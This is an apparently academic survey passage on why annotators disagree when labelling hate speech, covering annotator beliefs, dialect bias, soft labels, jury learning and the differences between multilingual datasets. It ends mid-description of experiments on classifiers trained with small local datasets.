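In both prescriptive and descriptive projects, researchers need to know why annotators disagree. Two people may label a post differently because they have different ideas of what is hateful, but also because one of them clicked the wrong button, or because they read a vague rule differently or made different guesses about a conversation that neither could see.

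### Four sources of disagreement

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had five crowdworkers label each of about 10,000 English tweets on Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. The workers judged whether a tweet was offensive, not whether it was hate speech. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, looked for the causes of disagreement in this dataset. Four of their example tweets illustrate the main possible causes.

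| Source of disagreement | Tweet | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | "In a singular voice, art across the world.." (labelled offensive) | Asking the annotator to look again |
| An unclear guideline | "2nd wave about to be a bitch" | A rule on swearing that attacks nobody |
| Missing context | "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" | The rest of the thread |
| A real difference of view | "#BlackLivesMatter is a terrorist organization" | Nothing, unless the guidelines impose an answer |

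Sandri and colleagues have no category for unclear guidelines and attribute the disagreement about swearing to annotators' subjectivity. Some people probably do find the word hurtful, but under OLID's guidelines any profanity counts as offensive, so the tweet has one correct label. So whether a disagreement comes from the annotators or the guidelines depends partly on how much the guidelines cover.

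A linguist identified the main cause of disagreement for each of 2,574 tweets on which the five workers had split three to two or four to one. One of these causes, "ambiguity", covers sarcasm, metaphor, quotation and similar devices.

| Cause | Split 3–2 | Split 4–1 | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 | 703 | 66% |
| Ambiguity | 302 | 201 | 20% |
| Missing information | 218 | 142 | 14% |
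| Sloppy annotation | 2 | 10 | 0.5% |

The figure for sloppy annotation is almost certainly too low. The linguist could recognise a slip only when the label was absurd, so a bored worker's mislabelling of a tweet full of swearing would have counted as subjectivity. Strict quality control had also removed many careless workers from this dataset, so the figure would not apply to other datasets. The figure for subjectivity is uncertain too, because nobody asked the workers for their reasons, and the linguist inferred personal bias largely from a tweet's divisive topic. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets and reached a kappa of 0.59 with the first. About 40% of all the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement.

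### Disagreements that annotators explained themselves

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) provides better evidence about why annotators disagree, because its annotators reviewed their own disagreements. Three people labelled each of just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, and they could see the earlier conversation. They first judged whether a comment might be "potentially toxic, polarizing, or otherwise negative" towards a person or group, which is broader than either hate speech or Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. If a comment had a toxic implication, they answered further questions to describe the implication.

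| Question | Average Fleiss' kappa | Lowest and highest language |
|---|---|---|
| Is the comment potentially toxic? | 0.42 | 0.32 and 0.60 |
| Does it answer the previous comment with a counterargument? | 0.19 | 0.08 and 0.32 |
| Is it toxic only because of rude words? | 0.41 | 0.20 and 0.57 |
| Whom is the implication about? | 0.36 | 0.03 and 0.81 |
| Does it concern a situation, a quality or behaviour? | 0.24 | 0.06 and 0.37 |
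| Is it positive, neutral or negative? | 0.14 | −0.05 and 0.29 |
| Does it express a stereotype? | 0.03 | −0.33 and 0.35 |

Some of these kappas overstate how much the annotators disagreed. Almost nine in ten of the Dutch labels for the positive-or-negative question were "negative", so a few exceptions were enough to push kappa below zero. Each annotator also answered the later questions about the implication they considered the main one, so they were sometimes judging different implications.

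Schouten and colleagues studied the causes of disagreements over 47 English comments in which all three annotators had seen a toxic implication. The annotators corrected their errors and sorted the remaining differences into four categories. "Orthogonal" answers differed but were all correct. "Subjective" ones came from different but defensible interpretations. In "disjunct" disagreements, an annotator usually rejected someone else's interpretation, and "conditional" ones followed directly from a disagreement on an earlier question. The table gives the results for three of the questions and omits conditional disagreements. Where causes were combined, it counts only the one listed lowest.

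| Result | Whom is it about? | What kind of claim is it? | Past, present or future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 68% | 38% | 34% |
| Error | 6% | 11% | 4% |
| Orthogonal | 11% | 23% | 38% |
| Subjective | 13% | 15% | 19% |
| Disjunct | 2% | 13% | 4% |

One commenter accused President Erdogan of trying to turn Turkey into an Islamic state and asked whether an earthquake was God's punishment. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, another recorded bad behaviour by Erdogan, and the third, bad behaviour by his government. The annotators accepted all three descriptions as correct, although an ordinary agreement score would count them as disagreement.

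Conditional disagreements were common on only two questions. If one annotator thinks a comment compares its target with another group and another annotator does not, they cannot agree on who the other group is. This explained the disagreement on 25 of the 47 comments for that question and on 16 for a follow-up about the type of group. On the remaining questions it explained at most one. Any dataset with a sequence of questions, such as OLID, can have the same problem, and counting each answer separately will then exaggerate how much its annotators disagree.

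The analysis supports the claim that many disagreements in detailed labelling are harmless. It reveals little about why people disagree over whether a comment is toxic at all, because it excluded comments whose toxicity was disputed. The annotators also knew their colleagues' answers when they reviewed their own, which may have made them more willing to accept other interpretations.

### What annotators' identities and beliefs change

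The clearest sign that members of a targeted group see more hate comes from a dataset by Akhtar and colleagues, which Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) describe in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit for hate speech, and separately for offensiveness and aggression. All six agreed on 69% of the tweets. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, all three immigrants had labelled the tweet hateful and all three controls had not. But three people cannot represent Muslim immigrants, and six annotators are too few to show how much of the difference came from the individuals rather than their group.

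For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people to rate the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity makes some difference of this kind almost certain, because it depends on whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, and people who have been harassed have more reason to leave. The same raters might differ less if they had to apply a written definition of hate speech.

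Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tried to separate who people are from what they believe. They recruited 641 Americans (85% white, 13% Black), who each rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five were anti-Black but contained no swearing, five contained swearing but attacked nobody, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among but not limited to Black Americans. The participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs. The table shows how their answers correlated with their offensiveness ratings.

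| Belief or political leaning | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | Not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |

Raters' beliefs mattered more than their race. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 from white raters, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Scores for racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.51 with offensiveness ratings, so they account for about 26% of the variation in those ratings (0.51² ≈ 0.26).

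That is a large effect for research of this kind, but the study's design makes part of it almost inevitable. The scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. Averaging over five posts also makes a person's tendencies look stronger than they would in a single label.

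The two columns show that conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but found the swearing more offensive. A dataset that uses the single label "offensive" for both kinds of post could therefore have the same number of offensive posts whether conservatives or liberals annotated it, but different posts would have the label.

In 2016 Zeerak Talat, who had co-written the Waseem and Hovy paper under an earlier surname, compared feminist and anti-racist activists with crowdworkers as annotators of 6,909 tweets. The annotators judged whether each tweet was racist, sexist, both or neither. Crowdworkers were more likely than activists to label tweets as hate speech. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, but this may only show that the activists were more consistent, and consistent labels can still be biased.

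### African American English

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether such biases reach classifiers. They trained the same simple type of classifier on five Twitter datasets, including the activists' labels, and ran each classifier on tweets by two groups of users. An earlier language model had identified one group's vocabulary as typical of African Americans and the other's as typical of white Americans. The table shows the share of each group's tweets that each of four classifiers flagged.

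| Training data | Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Talat's activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so the figures do not show how many flags were mistakes. To rule out differences in swearing, the researchers also compared only tweets that contained the same word, and the gap persisted in most comparisons but not all. Among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on the data of Founta and colleagues labelled 7.4% of the African American English tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the others. Among tweets with a spelling of the N-word that many Black people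 use in a friendly way, the classifier trained on Davidson and Warmsley's data labelled 58% of the African American English tweets as hate speech, compared with 65% of the others.

These results do not show that annotators caused the gap. Searches for words from Hatebase brought in many tweets in African American English, and a classifier could learn to associate the dialect with abuse from that sampling alone. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found more direct evidence in the labels of existing datasets, where tweets more likely to be in African American English were also more likely to be labeled toxic. They then told some crowdworkers a tweet's likely dialect, and those workers were less likely to call it offensive. Telling annotators about dialect is an easy way to supply the missing context, but it would not change the mind of someone who dislikes the dialect.

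The later experiments by Sap and colleagues gave mixed results. Among the 641 raters, neither race nor any measured belief was significantly related to how offensive people found the posts in African American English. Racist beliefs correlated significantly but very weakly (0.09) with calling those posts racist. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 real posts, some with slurs or swearing, and conservatives rated the posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist. The rater's race again made no difference. Recruiting more Black annotators is therefore not enough to prevent dialect bias, though there are other good reasons to do it.

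The same study compared Perspective's toxicity scores with people's ratings of racism. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The researchers suggest that Perspective reflected the first group's views better, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Some mismatch with both groups was also to be expected, because Perspective scored toxicity while the raters judged racism.

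### Five annotators split three to two

Five crowdworkers labelled the tweet "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist." Three called it offensive and two did not.

A majority vote labels the tweet offensive and discards the two dissenting votes. The result also depends on chance, as with the jokes in the previous section. If 60% of all possible annotators would call the tweet offensive, a new panel of five would label it not offensive about 32% of the time.

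A soft label keeps the proportions, in this case 0.6 offensive and 0.4 not offensive. During training, a classifier gets a penalty called cross-entropy, which depends on the probability q that it gives to "offensive":

penalty = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6. A classifier that is 99% sure the tweet is offensive gets a penalty of 1.85. With the majority label, the penalty is −ln q, so the classifier does best by being certain. Soft labels therefore teach a classifier to recognise divisive posts, but they don't record who disagreed.

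To keep that information, Davani and colleagues (2022) built models with a shared component that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator. For this tweet, the ideal model would predict "no" for two specific workers and "yes" for the other three. A user can combine these predictions by majority vote or report the split. The method needs many labels from each person, but more than 800 crowdworkers contributed to the dataset that contains this tweet.

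Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the operator decide whose opinions count by specifying a jury, such as one with a certain share of women or Black people. The model draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would vote and combines the votes. Suppose two of the three workers who found the tweet offensive were German. A jury drawn only from the non-Germans would vote two to one that it was not offensive, while a jury of three Germans and two others would probably vote that it was. In a trial, the juries practitioners chose changed 14% of classifications. Jury learning makes the choice of annotators visible, but the operator still has to justify that choice, and the predicted votes may differ from real ones.

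Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, replace the single label with a scale. Support for genocide is at one end, followed by threats of violence, dehumanisation, hostility and bias. Neutral speech is in the middle, and counterspeech and support for a group are at the other end. Annotators do not place a comment on the scale directly. They answer ten survey items on matters such as respect, insult, violence and genocide, and a statistical model combines the answers while correcting for how readily each person gives the more hateful ones:

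ln(p for answer k ÷ p for the next lower answer) = θ − δ − α − τ

Each probability is the chance that one rater chooses a given answer about one comment. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hateful it has to be for the item to apply, and τ is how hard it is to move up to answer k. α is the rater's "severity", a confusing term from exam marking, where a severe examiner gives low marks. A rater with a high α is less likely to choose the more hateful answer about the same comment.

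To simplify the correction, suppose that δ and τ are zero and that five raters answer a single yes-or-no item, such as "Does the tweet insult Germans?", with three saying yes and two saying no. If all five have the same α, the best estimate of θ is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + α.

| Panel | α | Vote | Estimated θ | Chance that an average rater says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to see insults | −1 | 3–2 | −0.6 | 36% |
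| Average | 0 | 3–2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Slow to see insults | 1 | 3–2 | 1.4 | 80% |

The same vote can therefore mean either that most people would see an insult or that most would not. To estimate α from real answers, Kennedy and colleagues had 11,143 American crowdworkers label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Each worker rated 20 new comments and six from a shared reference set. The overlaps let the model compare workers who had rated different comments.

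The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels. A language model trained on the data predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.66 for Jigsaw's toxicity score and only 0.42 for its identity attack score, even though identity attack is the Jigsaw attribute whose definition is closest to hate speech.

Giving each rater only one α is a weakness, because a single number cannot represent someone who is lenient about one kind of post and strict about another. Sap and colleagues found that conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, and swearing as more offensive. Kennedy and colleagues also removed raters whose answers looked unreliable. This is a sensible way to catch careless workers, but it could also remove people whose standards consistently depend on which group is attacked.

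### How well the methods work

In *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, Xu, Theune and Braun (2024) compared soft labels with two ways of combining separately trained models, one using small language models and the other using larger ones given written instructions. Lower cross-entropy means a closer match to the annotators' distribution of labels.

| Data | Soft labels | Several small models | Several instructed models |
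|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets, annotators not identified | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
| Abuse of chatbots, eight identified annotators | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The pattern makes sense, because a model can learn an annotator's habits only if the dataset records which labels that annotator gave. But the tweets provided 7,000 training examples and the chatbot conversations only 2,501, so dataset size may explain some of the difference. Releasing anonymous annotator IDs with every dataset would let researchers choose between the methods.

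The Learning With Disagreements competitions have tested many more systems. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, offensive language, abuse and misogyny. Leonardelli and colleagues report that its 14 best systems predicted the wrong majority label for 46% of the texts that had split annotators roughly evenly. This is close to guessing, but some of the error is unavoidable because the majority on such texts partly depends on which annotators saw them. Teams that tried Davani's approach got very different results, so the details of a system mattered as well as its general method.

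The 2025 edition used newer systems but did not include hate speech. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference. Irony is the most useful comparison for hate speech because the data came from social media and was labelled by 506 crowdworkers. The best system predicted the share of people who would call a reply ironic with an average error of about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every reply the same prediction. When predicting individual annotators' labels, it was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that guess.

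Systems did much better on the paraphrase and inference tasks, where the same four people had labelled the texts and explained their answers. On inference, the best system's error rate in predicting individual annotators' labels was 12.4%, against 34.5% for always predicting the most common label. Most hate speech datasets are more like the irony data, with many annotators who each contribute a few labels and no explanations.

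Demographic information helped some systems and not others. The team that won overall gave a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers, which improved its predictions substantially, while adding demographics made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity helped. The first result fits the finding by Sap and colleagues that beliefs matter more than race, because someone's past answers reveal their beliefs more directly than their age or gender does. But the winning team's method can't be used for people who have not labelled anything yet. The competition did not test that case, since every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

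## What changes when hate speech is annotated in many languages

A team that annotates hate speech in a new language can translate existing guidelines, but it still has to decide which local words are slurs, which local groups need protection and how to handle posts that mix two languages. Each team makes these decisions for itself, so "hate speech" labels can mean different things in different languages.

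### What does not translate

Translating the name of a category may change how annotators apply it. *Beleidigung*, the ordinary German word for an insult, is also the name of a criminal offence, so a German annotator may apply it more cautiously than an English speaker would apply "insult".

Labels borrowed from English can also change meaning. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, labelled 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian as toxic or not toxic. They define toxic language as behaviour that causes emotional or psychological harm, whereas Jigsaw asked whether a comment would make people leave a discussion. They credit their definition to Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, whose paper defined hate speech.

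Slurs are harder still, because many have no counterpart in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) tests hate speech classifiers in ten languages, using sentences that native speakers wrote starting from an English set. It leaves out the English tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the ten languages had no direct equivalents. Other languages have their own difficult cases, such as the Greek word *αδερφή*, which means "sister" or "nun" but is also a derogatory word for a gay man (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, *Explain the Flag*, 2026).

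The groups that people attack also differ between languages. Multilingual HateCheck covers seven protected groups in each language, but only some, such as women, appear in all ten languages. The Hindi sentences include lower-caste people and people from North-East India, while the Portuguese and Spanish ones include Indigenous people. But caste is not on the project's written list of protected characteristics, so an annotator who read the list literally could reject the project's own label for abuse of lower-caste people.

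Many people also mix languages or scripts within a post. Tunisian Arabic combines standard Arabic with Tamazight, Italian and French. Serbian commenters switch between the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and many people write Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. Translating posts into English first would avoid some of these problems, but *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) warns that translation can remove the social and cultural context that makes a post hateful.

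### Three datasets merged under one label

Researchers can easily merge datasets from different languages if each has a column called "hate speech". To demonstrate their tests, Röttger and colleagues trained one multilingual model on three sets of tweets, in Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They write that each set has a hate speech label whose definition matches the one they use, and they quote the definitions in an appendix.

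| Dataset | What counts as hate speech | Possible targets |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | Spreading or justifying hatred or violence, or trying to dehumanise, delegitimise, hurt or intimidate | Immigrants, Muslims and Roma |
| Portuguese | Attacking or diminishing a group, or inciting violence or hate against it | Groups defined by physical appearance, religion, origin, sexual orientation, gender identity "or other" characteristics |
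| Spanish | Disparaging a person or group | Anyone attacked for race, gender, religion, nationality or "other characteristics" |

The Spanish definition is misleading. The tweets come from HatEval, a competition described by Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*. That paper's introduction uses the open-ended definition to describe how people commonly define hate speech. The annotators had the narrower task of marking whether a tweet contained hate speech against women or immigrants.

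Suppose someone writes "They're all disgusting" about women, about Roma and about fat people.

| Target | Italian | Portuguese | Spanish, by the quoted definition | Spanish, by the label annotators used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Not hateful | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Roma | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | Not hateful, unless the writer means them as immigrants |
| Fat people | Not hateful | Hateful | Probably hateful | Not hateful |

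The Portuguese definition doesn't mention women by name, but Fortuna, Rocha da Silva and colleagues (2019) later sorted the tweets in *A Hierarchically-Labeled Portuguese Hate Speech Dataset* into subtypes that include sexism, hatred based on people's bodies, and hatred of fat women.

No two of the three label columns agree on all three insults. The definition that Röttger and colleagues use for testing differs from all three columns. It covers women and Roma but not fat people, because it does not list physical appearance. A model that had learned the Portuguese labels perfectly would therefore fail a test based on that definition if the test included an insult about weight.

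Direct contradictions between the merged labels are probably uncommon. The Spanish team searched for tweets about women and immigrants, and the Italian team searched for tweets about its own three groups, so few Italian tweets are likely to insult women. Gaps in coverage are a more serious problem. The model can learn about insults to fat people from the Portuguese tweets, but it will see few examples in Spanish or Italian. The combined model still did better than the separately trained ones on most tests, but its scores in the three languages measure performance on three different tasks.

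The agreement figures are just as hard to compare. Röttger and colleagues report an alpha of 0.38 for the Italian crowdworkers, and kappas of 0.45 for the Italian experts, 0.17 for Portuguese and 0.89 for Spanish. The Spanish annotators seem to have agreed with each other far more than the others did.

But the Spanish figure is not a kappa. It is the "average confidence" reported by the crowdsourcing platform, which combines agreement with the platform's estimate of each worker's reliability. To see how different the two can be, suppose that three equally reliable workers label each tweet and that confidence is the share who chose the winning label. Confidence is then 1 when they all agree and 2/3 when they split two to one. If u is the share of unanimous tweets:

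u + (1 − u) × 2/3 = 0.89

u = 0.67

On the remaining third of the tweets, one worker disagreed with the other two. Two workers chosen at random would therefore agree on every unanimous tweet and on a third of the others, or 78% overall. If 42% of the labels were "hateful", as in the released data, chance would produce 51% agreement, so kappa would be (0.78 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 0.55. The real value depends on details that Basile and colleagues do not report, but it could easily be close to the Italian experts' 0.45. Two experts also labelled every tweet afterwards, and the final label was the majority vote among the crowd's answer and the two experts' labels.

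Agreement was reported for only about half of the Italian tweets. The Portuguese figure, a Fleiss' kappa from 18 student volunteers, three of whom labelled each tweet, is low, which Fortuna and colleagues attribute to the use of non-experts. When a researcher relabelled the tweets with 81 detailed categories and a second annotator checked 500 of them, kappa was 0.72, but the merged model was trained on the students' labels.

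### Insulting one woman or all women

Projects that cover several languages, or a dialect with several sources, differ most visibly in how they treat an insult to an individual. *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (Gharbi, Arfaoui and colleagues, 2021) sorts 10,091 comments into hate, abusive and normal. Under its rules, a vulgar insult to one woman ("She is a bitch") is abusive, but the same insult to all women ("all women are bitches") is hate.

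The rule has a reasonable basis, because someone who insults one woman may have nothing against other women. But Gharbi and colleagues do not apply the same reasoning to ethnicity, and class any ethnic insult as hate, apparently even when it targets one person. An ethnic slur against a neighbour would therefore be labelled hate, while a sexist slur against the same neighbour would only be labelled abusive.

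In HatEval, by contrast, a sexist insult to an individual can count as hate speech. Annotators first decided whether a tweet was hateful towards women or immigrants, and then whether it targeted an individual or a group. One published example of hate speech is a string of insults to an Argentine congresswoman. In the Spanish test data, 95% of the hateful tweets about women targeted an individual, compared with 32% of those about immigrants. Under the Tunisian rule, most of the Spanish hate speech against women could be relabelled as ordinary abuse, while most of the hate speech against immigrants would keep its label.

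Other multilingual projects avoid the question or answer it in their own ways. OffensEval 2020, the competition described in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, covered Arabic, Danish, English, Greek and Turkish, but the only task in the languages other than English was to decide whether a post was offensive. HASOC, a series of competitions that began with Hindi, German and English, first separates hateful or offensive posts from the rest and then divides them into hate, offence and profanity. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis*, by Ousidhoum and colleagues, applies the parallel scheme described earlier to tweets in English, French and Arabic.

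AfriHate (2025), by Muhammad and colleagues, covers 15 African languages and distinguishes hate from abuse. According to Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, the team also recorded what the hatred was based on, such as ethnicity or politics, and argued for involving local communities in defining hate speech. The TextDetox toxicity data, made for a competition in rewriting rude texts politely, has only two labels, toxic and not toxic.

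The table gives the most likely label for each of the two Tunisian examples.

| Project | "She is a bitch" | "All women are bitches" |
|---|---|---|
| TEET | Abusive | Hate |
| HatEval | Hateful, individual target | Hateful, group target |
| OffensEval 2020 | Offensive | Offensive |
| HASOC | Offensive | Hate |
| Ousidhoum and colleagues | Kind of hostility, with gender recorded separately | Kind of hostility, with gender recorded separately |
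| AfriHate | Abusive, or hate if her sex seems to be the reason | Hate |
| TextDetox | Toxic | Toxic |

Annotators can have trouble with the distinction even when the guidelines settle it. In Multilingual HateCheck, a German sentence that uses a vulgar word for female genitals to insult one person counts as hateful. Some of the German annotators labelled such sentences as not hateful, which would have been correct under the Tunisian rule, but the project's language experts classed these labels as mistakes.

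TEET also shows how hard it is to follow a definition consistently. It defines hate as requiring a hostile intention that threatens or projects violence against a group, but its sample hateful comment, "Tunisia country of immorality", does not threaten anyone. Two native speakers each labelled half of the data, so the project could not measure their agreement.

When Gharbi and colleagues added about 6,000 comments from an older Tunisian dataset with the same three labels, their best F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.85. They suggest that the guidelines for the two datasets may have differed, although the older dataset also had a much larger share of normal comments.

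### Relabelling old posts under one definition

One remedy is to discard the old labels and relabel the data using a single definition, as Liartis and colleagues did for 1,600 tweets in English, French and Greek. The English and French tweets came from large collections that merge many earlier hate speech datasets. The Greek ones came from OffensEval 2020, because the team could not find a Greek dataset labelled for hate speech.

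One study adopted the UN's definition of hate speech and listed 12 characteristics that can make an attack hateful. The list includes political affiliation, occupation, addiction and physical appearance, so "Our politicians are lazy, useless crooks" could count as hate speech. The annotators were 18 volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. Three of them labelled each tweet "yes", "unsure" or "no".

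| | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Tweets with at least one "yes" and one "no" | 29% | 10% | 22% |
| Hateful by majority | 50% | 54% | 38% |
| Majority matches the original label | 66% | 57% | 72% |

None of the three alphas reaches Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80, and only the French one passes 0.667. The annotators therefore disagreed a good deal, despite their experience and a shared definition. Both the tweets and the annotators differed between languages, so the higher French alpha doesn't show that hate speech is easier to recognise in French.

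How disagreements were settled mattered as much as the language. The share of English tweets labelled as hate speech would be 27% if every disputed tweet counted as not hateful, and 64% if every disputed tweet counted as hateful.

The new majority labels matched the old labels poorly. Half of the English tweets were hateful by the new majority, so random old labels would have matched 50% of the time, and the actual ones matched only 66% of the time. For French, random labels would have matched between 46% and 54% of the time, depending on how many of them were "hateful", and the actual ones matched 57% of the time.

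Part of the mismatch comes from the new definition, which covers attacks based on occupation and political affiliation. If an older dataset's definition left these out, its labels would differ from the new ones even if its annotators had made no mistakes. The team also chose tweets for variety, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how many labels in the full collections are wrong.

The direction of the errors also differed. The earlier English labels missed many tweets that the volunteers found hateful, while the earlier Greek labels marked too many, which is expected because the Greek annotators had been asked about offensive language. The French labels may have erred in both directions, since Liartis and colleagues describe them as too narrow in one place and too inclusive in another. Surprisingly, the Greek offensiveness labels matched the new hate speech labels better than the French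 hate speech labels did.

### One language in several countries

Many of the same differences can occur within a single language. "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation for a Pakistani person in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom. The Spanish verb *fregar*, literally "to scrub", can carry a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives both examples and examines which countries' speech the datasets contain.

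Researchers collected the IDs of tweets in 19 English, Arabic and Spanish datasets, then asked Twitter for each tweet's location tag and its author's stated location. They used an automatic mapping service to turn the stated locations into countries, and at least 92% of these matches were correct in manual checks. They then compared the tweet authors' countries with those of Twitter users, Facebook and Instagram users, and all speakers of each language.

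| | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a known country | 50,116 | 247,408 | 13,273 |
| Share of all posts in the surveyed datasets | 8% | 52% | 27% |
| Main countries | United States and United Kingdom | Jordan | Chile and Spain |
| Examples of under-represented countries | India, Nigeria and Pakistan | Egypt, Algeria and Iraq | Colombia, Venezuela and Peru |
| Correlation with Twitter's users by country | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

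The correlations suggest different causes. English datasets over-represent the United States largely because Twitter did. Jordan dominates the Arabic data because the largest dataset came from a deliberate search for users there, and Chile's large share comes from a project that used Chilean slang as search terms. A deliberate focus on one country is harmless if people using the dataset know about it, but the English datasets almost never mentioned one.

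The English estimate is the weakest because it covers only 8% of the posts. People who state their location may differ from those who don't, and a country is an imperfect stand-in for a culture, as Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge. But the other 92% of posts would have to be very different from these for the English datasets to be representative of India or Nigeria.

Annotators may also come from different places than the texts they label. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets documented that the annotators' origins at least partly matched those of the texts. None of the English datasets documented the origins of both. Founta and colleagues, for example, had their English tweets labelled by crowdworkers, 48% of whom were from Venezuela. Mismatches can occur in Spanish too. The experts who checked HatEval's Spanish tweets, including the insults to the Argentine congresswoman,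 were native or near-native speakers of the Spanish of Spain.

Lee and colleagues (2023) built the CREHate dataset to measure how much an annotator's country affects the labels. People from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States labelled the same English posts. The majority labels of all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Between the two countries that differed most, the majority labels differed on 26%.

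The first figure can make cultural differences look larger than they are. Even if there were none, but each country's small panel had an independent 10% chance of departing from the shared label, all five panels would agree on only about 59% of posts (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and any two would differ on 18%. Lee and colleagues did find statistically significant differences between countries, so chance isn't the whole explanation. They traced most of the disagreement to different readings of sarcasm and to annotators' personal biases on divisive topics, which also divide people within a country.

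Tonneau and colleagues recommend choosing texts and annotators from the same stated place. This would help with words like *fregar*, but it would not determine which country's standard a platform should apply when a Pakistani user writes "Paki" to a British one.

### Whether English is losing its dominance

Researchers disagree about whether the English share of hate speech datasets is shrinking. Tonneau and colleagues found 75 available datasets in eight widely spoken languages, with 29 in English and 12 in Arabic, the next most common. They report that the English share fell steadily from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Wang and colleagues looked for the same decline in their larger survey and found a stable share. They suggest that the surveys' different scopes and search methods may explain the conflict.

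The surveys searched differently. Tonneau's team ran a separate web search for each of its eight languages and kept only the hate speech datasets it could obtain. This removed half of the Indonesian datasets it had identified and 38% of the Portuguese ones. Wang's team also included offensive and abusive language, and used English keywords to search for recent papers.

A simpler explanation is that the two teams calculated different shares. Tonneau's team gives 39% for 2023, which is also the English share of all 75 datasets, so the figure appears to be cumulative. Wang's team compared the datasets published in each year, leaving out years with three or fewer datasets.

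The cumulative share of datasets in English can fall for years while the yearly share stays the same. Suppose researchers published two datasets in 2016, both in English, and ten in each later year, four of them in English. The yearly share would be 40% from 2017 to 2023, but the cumulative share would fall from 100% in 2016 to 42% in 2023. So the two findings are compatible. Researchers began making datasets in other languages soon after 2016, but there is little evidence that they have been shifting away from English since then.

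### How much local data a classifier needs

Most languages will not get dozens of datasets, so it matters how useful a small one can be. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) simulated this scarcity in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian by using only part of an existing dataset in each language.

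They drew random samples of 12 sizes, from 10 posts to 2,000, and repeated each draw ten times because small samples vary a lot. They trained five kinds of model on every sample. One was a language model made for that sample's language. The other four were versions of XLM-T, a multilingual model already trained on tweets in more than 30 languages. One version was trained to detect hate speech using only the local sample, while the other three were first trained on 20,000 English posts, with a different dataset for each version. They trained 3,000 models in total.

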